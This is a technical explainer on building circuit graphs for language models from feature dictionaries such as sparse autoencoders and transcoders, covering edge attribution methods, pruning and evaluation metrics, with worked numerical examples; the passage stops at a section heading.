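# Feature dictionaries beyond sparse autoencoders as nodes in circuit graphs

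## What is a circuit graph, and what does a feature dictionary add to it?

A circuit graph describes how a neural network produced an output. Its nodes are units of the network's internal activity, and its edges measure the influence of one unit on another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, draw such graphs mostly for language models. How much a graph explains depends heavily on its nodes. Even an accurate edge explains little if it connects two large blocks of a network. To get finer nodes, researchers often train a feature dictionary, which is a large set of directions learned from the network's activity, only a few of which are active at any moment. The sparse autoencoder is the best-known way to learn one, but other methods also produce units that can serve as nodes in the same kind of graph.

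### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies one position in the sequence. At every position the model keeps a vector of $d$ numbers called the residual stream. This vector begins as a learned code for the token, and every layer then adds to it twice, once from an attention block and once from a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write layer $\ell$ as

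$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out the normalisation steps that rescale the vector before each block. The residual stream at any layer is therefore the token's initial code plus the sum of everything that earlier blocks have added. Circuit tracing relies on this sum, because it lets an analyst ask how much of a later quantity came from a particular earlier block.

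Each attention block contains several heads, which carry information between positions. A head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones, and turns the results into weights. It then adds a weighted mix of the value vectors from those positions to the current position's residual stream.

The MLP works on one position at a time. Many recent models, including Meta's Llama 3, have a gated MLP. With $x$ as its input, it computes

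$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,a,$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of $a$ is one hidden neuron. The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ is the down projection, and its $i$-th column is the direction that neuron $i$ adds to the residual stream. The vector $a$ is usually several times longer than $x$. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

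### From components to a graph

Together, these operations form a computational graph that runs from input tokens to logits without loops. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of this graph. Its nodes may be whole components, such as one layer's MLP, or smaller units, such as features, and its edges represent the flow of information between them.

A capable model completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state and then that state's capital. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined this case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. They found an intermediate step that represents Texas, and they could manipulate it. In graph form, an edge runs from the token "Dallas"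 to a Texas node, and edges run from the Texas node and the "capital" nodes to the logit for "Austin". An experimenter can test this graph by replacing the Texas representation with another state's, which should change the output to that state's capital.

A graph with whole MLPs as nodes could not represent this account because it would have no node for Texas. It might still show that an MLP in the middle layers, at the position of "Dallas", mattered for the answer.

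The Dallas graph covers one prompt, whereas much of the earlier circuit research studied whole tasks. An analyst would collect many prompts that exercise the same ability, average the influence scores over them, and judge the circuit by how well it recovered the model's performance on those prompts. Single-prompt graphs became common after *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs, whose edges measure linear effects between the units active on one prompt. Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Ameisen describe these graphs as "execution traces" in a joint review of circuit research with Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others. A trace can show how a model computed 57 + 39 without showing how it adds two numbers in general. Likewise, the Dallas graph does not show how the model stores facts about states and capitals. To find a general algorithm, a researcher has to compare the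 graphs of many related prompts.

### Why researchers turned to learned dictionaries

The MLP's hidden neurons are natural candidates for nodes because the model already has them and each has its own activation. But many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An edge into such a neuron is hard to interpret because a reader can't tell which of these four kinds of text the influence concerns.

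The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) count features as in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature's value to a stated tolerance. Their smallest example packs two features into one number. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ independently equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and store only the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder estimates $f_1$ as $\max(0, h)$ and $f_2$ as $\max(0, -h)$. It is wrong only when both features are active, which makes $h$ zero and happens with probability $p^2$. The decoder recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, about 99 per cent when $p$ is 0.01, whereas the best linear decoder recovers half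 of it at any $p$. The packing works because the features are sparse, so they are rarely active together, and because the decoder is nonlinear.

Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions sit at 45 degrees to two neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features even though the directions do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this result using an example with one on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each followed by a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

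The case for dictionaries holds despite this doubt, because it requires only the weaker premise that meaningful directions often don't align with single neurons. This is most plausible in the residual stream. The MLP's nonlinearity acts on each hidden neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special role in the computation. The residual stream's axes have no such role, as Barez and colleagues note, so a feature there may lie along any direction.

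### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few active features. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion samples from an MLP with 512 neurons, with dictionaries that ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. For an activation vector $h$, the encoder, the decoder and the training loss are

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = Dz + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

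The entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the feature's read vector, the direction in $h$ that raises the activation. Column $i$ of $D$ is its write vector, the direction the feature contributes to the reconstruction $\hat h$. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the sum of the activations.

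Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of active features, small. A count gives training no useful gradient, so the loss penalises the sum of the activations instead. The columns of $D$ usually have length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without switching any feature off, by shrinking every activation and lengthening the columns to compensate.

The function $\sigma$ decides which features count as active, and three versions of it recur in the literature:

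- ReLU keeps positive entries and sets negative ones to zero.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the sparsity directly and makes the penalty on $z$ unnecessary.
- JumpReLU keeps an entry at its full value if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and otherwise sets it to zero.

Once $D$ is known, older dictionary-learning methods search for the best sparse $z$ separately for every vector $h$. The encoder is a shortcut that avoids this search. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these older methods and chose the autoencoder partly because it scales to very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger solver might recover features that the model itself cannot use.

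### SAE features as nodes

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turned SAE features into the nodes of a causal graph. They worked with Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer, each with 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. At every one of these places they rewrote the activation as

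$$h = \sum_i z_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon(h),$$

where $d_i$ is the write vector of feature $i$ and $\varepsilon(h)$ is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The two sides are equal by construction, so the rewriting leaves the model's output unchanged. But it splits one opaque vector into separate parts, and each part at each token position becomes a node. The nodes for $\varepsilon(h)$ are the error nodes.

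Error nodes keep the graph complete but leave part of it unexplained, since each error node is a whole vector without an interpretation. In these SAEs, the errors accounted for only 1 to 15 per cent of the activations' variance, but when Marks and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream, the model's performance on the task collapsed.

To find the circuit for a task, they took pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and summarised the model's choice as a number, in this case the difference between the log probabilities of "are" and "is". For every node, they estimated how much this number would change if the node took its value from the other prompt. They averaged the estimates over many pairs, discarded the nodes whose effect fell below a threshold, and filtered the edges in a similar way to get the circuit. Where the sentences shared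 no template, they first summed each feature's effects over all positions, so that each feature appears only once in the graph.

One of these circuits covers sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb still to come has to agree with "athlete". Its 86 nodes can be read as a series of steps. Early features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others mark the start of the relative clause, and features at the end of the clause promote the matching verb form. This account is incomplete, since the circuit recovered only 21 per cent of the model's performance when every node outside it was held at its average value. Across their agreement tasks, Marks and colleagues report that fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. The comparison somewhat favours the features, because a single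 error node holds far more information than a single neuron. They also used "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, not just the hidden neurons of an MLP, so the figure does not establish how well hidden neurons would perform.

Readable nodes also let people edit a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. They inspected the 67 features in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, and the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. They gave up on the same procedure with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

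### What any node needs

Little in this construction is specific to SAEs. A unit can be an internal node if it has an activation on each input and we can compute how earlier nodes influence that activation and how the unit influences later nodes. For an SAE feature, the encoder computes the activation, and the read and write vectors connect the feature to the rest of the model.

At the ends of the graph, input tokens have only outgoing edges and logits have only incoming ones. Methods differ in how they treat error nodes. Marks and colleagues compute edges into and out of them, whereas the open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes only the edges out of them, to features and logits.

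Influence on the node can be the hardest of the three requirements to meet. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda observe in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a path through an MLP soon becomes unmanageable.

| Candidate node | What sets its activation | Where it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse code | A solver finds sparse coefficients for a known dictionary, separately for each activation vector | Along its dictionary column, at the place the dictionary describes |
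| Factorisation feature | A matrix factorisation splits activations, derivatives or weights into directions and coefficients | Usually along the direction it recovers |
| Transcoder feature | A sparse encoder reads the MLP's input | Into the same MLP's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature | A sparse encoder reads the residual stream at one layer | Into that layer's MLP output and those of all later layers |
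| Attention feature | A sparse code describes an attention block's output or computation | Into the attention block's output |
| Neuron | The MLP's own weights and nonlinearity | Along its column of the down projection |

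## How are the edges computed once the nodes are chosen?

If only linear operations lie between two nodes, a single matrix product gives the exact edge weight. Transformers also contain nonlinear operations, and methods for computing edges differ mainly in how they handle these nonlinearities.

### The direct edge

Let $s$ be a feature with activation $a_s$ and write vector $w_s$, and let $t$ be a later feature with read vector $r_t$. The source feature adds the vector $a_s w_s$ to the residual stream. A matrix $J$ converts this addition into the resulting change at the place where the target feature reads. The edge is

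$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, r_t^{\top} J\, w_s .$$

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, with $a_s = 2$, $w_s = (1, 0)$, $r_t = (1, 1)$ and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $J w_s = (0.5, 0.2)$. Its dot product with $r_t$ is 0.7, and multiplying by the activation gives an edge of 1.4. The source therefore contributes 1.4 to the target's preactivation, the score an encoder computes before applying ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU.

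$J$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al.) computes it by freezing the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation steps and the outputs of the MLPs at their values on the prompt. Every remaining operation is linear, so $J$ becomes a sum over all the paths from source to target. A path that stays in the residual stream for one layer contributes the identity matrix at that step. A path that passes through an attention head contributes the attention weight times the head's matrix, which maps the residual stream at one position to what the head writes at another. The $J$ above could come from a single head with an attention weight of 0.5 and a matrix with rows $(1, 0)$ and $(0.4, 2)$.

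The same formula works for other kinds of node. A token's embedding or an error node's error vector replaces $a_s w_s$, and a logit's read vector comes from the model's unembedding matrix. A cross-layer transcoder feature has one write vector for each layer it writes to, so its edge is the sum of the products for all those layers before the target. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for training such transcoders, uses the same product, with $J$ running from the output of one MLP to the input of a later one.

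One backward pass from a target's read vector computes the edges into that target from all earlier nodes. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start at the logits and compute incoming edges only for the nodes that seem most influential so far.

### Exact in the replacement model, approximate in the original

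These edges describe a modified copy of the network called the local replacement model. To build it for one prompt, an analyst replaces each MLP's output with the dictionary's reconstruction, adds the reconstruction error back as a constant, and freezes the attention weights and normalisation divisors. On that prompt, all the copy's activations and logits match the original model's exactly. Each feature's preactivation equals the sum of its incoming edges, apart from constant offsets, and the only remaining nonlinearities are the features' activation functions.

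Matching the original on one prompt does not guarantee the same response to a change. In the example above, suppose the source position also holds a vector $(0, 1)$ from another source. The same head carries it to the target, where it adds 1.0, for a total of 2.4. Based on the edge weight, removing the source feature should lower the total to 1.0. But if the removal also reduces the head's attention to that position from 0.5 to 0.3, the remaining contribution falls to 0.6, and the true drop is 1.8 instead of 1.4, ignoring anything the head reads from other positions.

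An attribution graph computed with frozen attention weights can miss the influence of a relevant word. In *Circuit Tracing*, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing where the attention heads attend, which the graph cannot show.

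They also measured how well their graphs predict the effects of real interventions. On 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in the graph, one at a time, and recorded how the later features changed. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. In a separate test, they perturbed the original and replacement models in the same way and compared how their internal states changed. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the agreement weakened over further layers.

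Successful interventions on a direct edge are weaker evidence than they look, because the target has to respond almost by construction. With attention frozen, suppressing a feature subtracts its write vector, and the target's read vector picks up the subtraction through the same matrix that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard the knock-on effects as the real test. If feature A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A should also weaken C.

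### Paths that cross a nonlinearity

The frozen Jacobian works for transcoder features because transcoders replace the MLPs. A path between SAE features in the residual streams of neighbouring layers still passes through a real MLP, so its slope depends on the activations at which it is measured. The same problem arises when scoring a node's effect on the model's final output.

Marks and colleagues scored each node by estimating how much a measure of the model's choice, here called $m$, would change if the node took its value from a comparison prompt. Activation patching makes this swap and measures the change directly, which takes a separate run for every node. Three cheaper methods use gradients to estimate it:

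- **Attribution patching** takes the gradient of $m$ with respect to the node's activation $v$ on the original prompt and multiplies it by $\Delta v$, the difference between the node's values on the two prompts. One backward pass covers all nodes, but the estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way.
- **Integrated gradients** move from the comparison value to the original value in small steps, average the gradients along the way, and multiply the average by $\Delta v$. More steps give a better average but need more backward passes.
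- **RelP**, short for relevance patching, also multiplies one gradient by $\Delta v$, but takes the gradient in a copy of the model with simpler nonlinearities. The forward pass is unchanged.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) gives the RelP rules for a model like Llama 3. RMSNorm, the model's normalisation step, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, and RelP treats this divisor as a constant. SiLU, the nonlinearity in the model's gated MLPs, multiplies a number $x$ by the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and RelP treats the logistic factor as a constant. RelP also treats attention weights as constants.

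A gated MLP still multiplies two quantities that both depend on its input. With the logistic factors frozen as a vector $c$, the hidden activations are $a = c \odot (W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)$. By the product rule, the gradient has one term for each factor that contains $x$. Each term multiplied by $x$ equals $a$, so the total is $2a$. RelP's half rule halves the gradient at the product, which reduces the total to $a$. Without it, a path's score would double at every gated MLP it crossed.

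The methods can be compared on a single neuron whose gate and up inputs both equal the activation $v$ of one feature. The neuron's output is then $m(v) = v^2/(1+e^{-v})$. On the original prompt, $v = 2$ and the output is 3.52.

| Method | Change from $v=0$ to $v=2$ | Change from $v=1$ to $v=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (true change) | 3.52 | 2.79 |
| Attribution patching | 7.89 | 3.94 |
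| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 3.92 | 2.91 |
| RelP without the half rule | 7.05 | 3.52 |
| RelP | 3.52 | 1.76 |

RelP is exact in the first column because its slope, 1.76, is the slope of the straight line from zero to the neuron's current output. When the comparison value is 1, this line is too shallow, so RelP underestimates the change. Integrated gradients are close in both columns but need ten times as many backward passes.

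"Integrated gradients" also covers several procedures whose scores are not interchangeable. The original method attributes an output to the network's inputs, and Arora and colleagues describe three ways to extend it to internal nodes. The first, used by Marks and colleagues, moves the node's own activation between its two values while the prompt stays the same. The second moves the whole input from one prompt to the other, averages the gradient at the node, and multiplies by the node's total change. The third, conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step by the node's change during that step. Conductance follows most directly from the original definition, but recent benchmarks do not use it.

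How well RelP performs depends on the size of the nodes and the method it is compared with. In *RelP* (2025), Jafari, Eberle, Khakzar and Nanda compared it with attribution patching on 100 prompts in which the model has to name the right one of two people. Across eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, RelP approximated activation patching more closely than attribution patching did, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues then tested RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the nodes are attention heads and whole MLPs. They measured how far a circuit's behaviour departs from the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower scores are better. Over five tasks in Llama 3.1, RelP and plain attribution patching both averaged 0.08, while two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.10 and 0.16. RelP therefore does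 not always improve on attribution patching. It also does better than integrated gradients when the nodes are individual neurons.

### Direct and total effects

Suppose the source feature in the first example, with its direct edge of 1.4, also raises an intermediate feature $u$, and that increase in $u$ adds 0.4 to the target. The direct effect is still 1.4, but the total effect is 1.8. If $u$ is a node in the graph, the edges into and out of $u$ already represent the extra 0.4, so an edge of 1.8 from source to target would count it twice. The total effect measures how much the target would change if someone removed the source and let the consequences run through the network.

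If an analyst blocks the gradient at the MLPs between source and target, it measures the source's direct effect on the target. Otherwise it measures the total effect. Arora and colleagues tested both on subject-verb agreement, starting from 1,000 neurons and keeping only the strongest edges. With the block, RelP retained over 80 per cent of the model's performance using about 100,000 edges. Integrated gradients and RelP without the block both did worse at the same number of edges.

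Raw edge weights are hard to compare across a graph, because an edge with a large weight may lead into a node that hardly affects the answer. Arora and colleagues therefore divide each edge's weight by the target node's activation, which gives the share of that activation that the source node accounts for, and then multiply the result by the target's score for the final output.

### Pruning by indirect influence

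A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so an analyst has to decide which parts to keep. *Circuit Tracing* ranks nodes by their influence on the logit along all paths, not just by the size of their direct edge to it, since an important early feature may act only through later ones.

The method takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$. Its entries give the influence along single edges, those of $A^2$ the influence along paths of two edges, and so on. The total is

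$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

This series converges because it has only finitely many nonzero terms, though infinite series of this kind need not converge in general. Information in the graph moves only forwards, so no path visits a node twice. A path in a graph of $n$ nodes therefore has at most $n-1$ edges, and $A^n$ and all higher powers are zero.

Suppose a graph has a token $e$, two features $p$ and $q$, and a logit $y$. The logit receives 75 per cent of its input from $p$ and 25 per cent from $q$. Feature $q$ receives half its input from $e$ and half from $p$, and $p$ receives all of its input from $e$. The influence of $q$ on the logit is 0.25. The influence of $p$ is 0.75 directly plus $0.5 \times 0.25$ through $q$, or 0.875. The token's influence is 1, although no edge joins it to the logit, because all input to the other nodes traces back to it. The longest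 path, $e \to p \to q \to y$, has three edges, so the series ends at $A^3$.

If the graph includes several logits, the method weights each by the probability of its token. It then keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80 per cent of the total influence. Next it scores each remaining edge by multiplying its rescaled weight by the influence of its target, and keeps the edges that account for about 98 per cent of the total score. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand so that a person could read the graphs.

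The ranking of features by indirect influence was checked on 20 prompts by switching off each feature and measuring how much the output distribution changed. Indirect influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by the direct edge to the logit and then the feature's activation alone. However, the ranking ignores signs, so two strong paths with opposite signs count as two large influences even if their combined effect on the logit is close to zero.

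### Edges learned from many prompts

All the edges so far belong to a single prompt or to an average over prompts that an analyst scored one by one. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, estimate them from recorded activity instead. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model once on every prompt in a dataset and stores the activations of the nodes. It then predicts the nodes at a later place in the model, $Z_j$, as a weighted sum of those at an earlier place, $Z_i$:

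$$\hat B = \arg\min_B\; \lVert Z_j - B^{\top} Z_i \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert_1 .$$

The penalty on $B$ sets most weights to zero, and the remaining nonzero weights become the edges. Because the regression always predicts later nodes from earlier ones, the graph cannot contain a loop. The method needs no backward passes and produces one circuit for the whole dataset.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on InterpBench, a set of small transformers whose true circuits are known. Across 17 tasks, its circuits differed from the true ones by 3.16 edges on average, and it took 16.3 seconds per task. Most of its errors were missing edges. Attribution patching with integrated gradients was off by 2.98 edges on average and took 49.1 seconds, while plain attribution patching was off by 3.61 edges and took 33.7 seconds. The nodes in this test were parts of the model itself, so the result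 doesn't establish the same accuracy for SAE features, for which no true circuit is available.

When Yin and colleagues applied the method to SAE features in GPT-2 small, using sentences from a grammar dataset, they traced a feature for words ending in "-self" from layer 8 to layer 12. But the graph also linked the "-self" feature in layer 12 to a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11, probably because the two often occur in the same sentences. Regression cannot distinguish co-occurrence from real influence, and Yin and colleagues warn against reading the edge weights as exact causal effects. An edge computed from the read and write vectors avoids this error because it requires a path through the model's weights.

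CircuitLasso was also tested on the biography experiment of Marks and colleagues. On Pythia-70M, it selected features in 36.5 seconds, compared with 257.6 seconds for the original procedure, and the edited classifier's accuracy for profession was slightly higher, at 90.5 per cent. The experiment used only the regression from one layer's features to the profession label, so it supports CircuitLasso as a fast way to find relevant features but does not test its edges between features.

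### When an intervention changes the active set

An attribution graph contains the features that were active before anyone intervened. If an intervention switches a new feature on, the graph has no node for it.

This matters most for TopK SAEs, because a feature there can switch on or off abruptly. Suppose an SAE keeps the two largest scores, and features A, B and C have scores of 5.0, 1.0 and 0.9. Their activations are then 5.0, 1.0 and 0. An intervention at an earlier layer shifts the scores to 4.8, 0.9 and 1.0. B and C each move by only 0.1, but C overtakes B, so the new activations are 4.8, 0 and 1.0. A standard graph adds the score changes only to the features that were already active, so it predicts 4.8, 0.9 and 0. This is correct for A but misses almost all of the change in B and C.

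Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens in five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each covering two neighbouring layers of a small Pythia model. Setting a single feature to zero in the earlier layer changed the set of active features in the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the change in activations, measured by squared length. When Li reduced a feature's activation by only a tenth, the active set changed in 19 to 25 per cent of cases.

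Li's remedy, the margin graph, keeps the predicted score change for every feature in the next layer, including the inactive ones, adds these changes to the old scores, and applies the TopK rule again. In the example it correctly predicts 4.8, 0 and 1.0. Li proves that the method is exact whenever the transformer block between the two layers responds linearly to the intervention. Real blocks do not, but for the pair at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the median error still fell from 0.739 with the standard graph to 0.121 with the margin graph. Li divides the size of the prediction's error by the size of the true change, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and predicting no change scores 1.

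ReLU SAEs have much less of this problem because a ReLU feature's activation falls smoothly to zero. With ReLU, all three features in the example would be active both before and after the intervention, and the standard graph would be exact. In the one ReLU pair that Li tested, some feature crossed zero in 69 per cent of cases, but these features made up only 5 per cent of the change in activations. The standard graph's median error was 0.075, and selecting again lowered it to 0.022. JumpReLU should fall between the two, since its activations jump at a threshold but one feature becoming active does not make another inactive. Li did not measure any JumpReLU pairs.

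Predicting the effects of interventions with the margin graph can be slower than running the block again. On a data-centre graphics processor, predicting 48 interventions at one position took 10.3 milliseconds, while rerunning the block for each of them took 2.93 milliseconds in total. The predictions also become less accurate as more features change together. When Li removed all 16 active features of the Pythia-70M pair at once, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly above the standard graph's 0.631. Integrated gradients followed by a new selection reduced the error to 0.124, using five derivative evaluations for each set of features.

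The cutoff also affects comparisons between dictionaries. Li trained SAEs on the same model from different random starting points and rewrote each feature vector of one SAE as a sparse combination of the other's vectors. Using these combinations, Li could reconstruct 85 per cent of one graph from the other, again by squared size, when the second graph kept all its features, but only 47 per cent when it kept just the active ones. Adding back the 10 per cent of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered about three quarters of the drop. Two graphs can therefore appear to differ because similar features fell on opposite sides of the cutoff.

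Better predictions of the activations did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into layer 4 of Pythia-70M and compared the effect on subject-verb agreement with that of the real intervention. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 logits for the margin graph, 0.146 for the standard graph, and 0.237 for predicting no change.

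The explanation is the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation that it fails to reconstruct. When C replaces B in the example, the reconstruction loses B's write vector and gains C's, each at a strength of about 1. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the reconstruction moves by about 1.4, even though the model's activation may barely have moved. In the real model, the reconstruction error shifts the other way and cancels most of this jump. Li's test kept the old reconstruction error, so the jump went into the model uncancelled. The standard graph predicts no jump and stays closer to the model's actual change. When Li inserted the exact new activations together with the old reconstruction error, the average error was still 0.269, which supports this account.

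The same omission makes predictions less accurate when they pass through several dictionaries in a row. Li predicted the effect of an intervention two layers later by decoding the predicted activations at the middle layer and passing the result on. The relative error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph, which is hardly better than predicting no change. A single derivative through both blocks, which stayed in the residual stream, had an error of 0.053.

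## How is a choice of nodes judged?

A good score on one measure does not guarantee a good one on another, as Li's margin graphs show. Researchers therefore test nodes at three stages: the dictionary by itself, the model with the dictionary's reconstructions inserted, and the finished graph.

### The dictionary on its own

Reconstruction error usually appears as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If $h_n$ is the activation vector of sample $n$, $\hat h_n$ its reconstruction and $\bar h$ the mean activation, then

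$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_n \lVert h_n - \hat h_n\rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert h_n - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

Perfect reconstruction gives 0, and predicting the mean every time gives 1. For a transcoder, $h_n$ is the MLP's output, since that is what the transcoder predicts. Some software computes the ratio for each vector and then averages the ratios, which gives more weight to vectors near the mean. For example, if two vectors have squared distances from the mean of 1 and 9, and squared errors of 0.5 and 0.9, the formula above gives 0.14 and the averaged version gives 0.30.

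FVU means little without L0, because a dictionary can lower its error by using more features. Even a dictionary that scores well on both may reveal no structure. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, by giving each activation vector its own feature.

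Researchers also test whether the features mean anything, usually with language models as judges. In a simulation test, one model writes an explanation of a feature from examples, and another uses the explanation to predict the feature's activation on every token of new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a detection test, which takes less compute. The judge uses the explanation to predict only which sequences activate the feature, from a mixture of activating and random ones. A sorting test needs no written explanation. The judge sees typical examples of two features and matches a further example to the right one.

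Explanations that are too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on the word stop" has perfect recall because it covers every real activation, but poor precision because it also covers many sentences where the feature doesn't fire. A detection test with random controls would barely penalize this, since few random sequences contain "stop". The problem is worse in larger dictionaries, which have more specific features.

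Sparse probing starts from a concept instead of a feature. Karvonen and colleagues find the $k$ features whose mean activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, and train a linear classifier on those features alone. High accuracy at $k=1$ means a single feature nearly matches the concept. But someone has to choose the concepts, and a low score may only mean that the model represents different concepts from the chosen ones.

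To measure stability, a researcher trains the dictionary twice from different random starting points and looks for each feature's nearest counterpart in the other run. With write vectors $d_i$ and $d'_j$, a common score is

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j).$$

Several features can share one counterpart here, and a wider second dictionary raises the score because it contains more candidates. One-to-one matching is stricter.

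### The model with the dictionary inserted

The next stage replaces the model's real activations with the reconstructions and compares the predictions. If $p$ and $q$ are the next-token probabilities before and after the replacement, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Top-token agreement is the share of cases in which both models rank the same token first. It depends heavily on the choice of prompts. *Circuit Tracing* counts only tokens that the original model predicts correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, which leaves out the easy ones and makes the test harder.

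Added loss is the increase in cross-entropy, the average negative log probability of the true next token. Many papers convert it into "loss recovered":

$$\frac{L_{\text{rec}} - L_0}{L_{\text{orig}} - L_0},$$

where $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the original loss, $L_{\text{rec}}$ the loss with reconstructions and $L_0$ the loss after setting the activations to zero. Suppose these are 2.0, 2.5 and 12.0. The dictionary then recovers 95 per cent of the loss, which sounds excellent, but only because zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model and makes the denominator huge. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, divides the added loss by the original loss instead and subtracts the result from 1. On the same numbers, that score would be 75 per cent.

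Gao and colleagues propose lost training compute as a more natural scale. When they inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss by the zero-ablation formula, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows, so for a strong model, a small increase in loss can be equivalent to losing most of the training compute. An increase from 2.0 to 2.5 represents far more lost compute than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

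The conversion needs a curve of loss against compute for comparable models, which few researchers outside large laboratories can fit well. The GPT-4 figure also comes from one SAE at one layer, whereas a circuit graph may need dictionaries at every layer, whose errors compound. However, a large added loss does not by itself rule out a good circuit, because a model that has become worse at predicting text in general may still perform the one behaviour under study.

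### The graph

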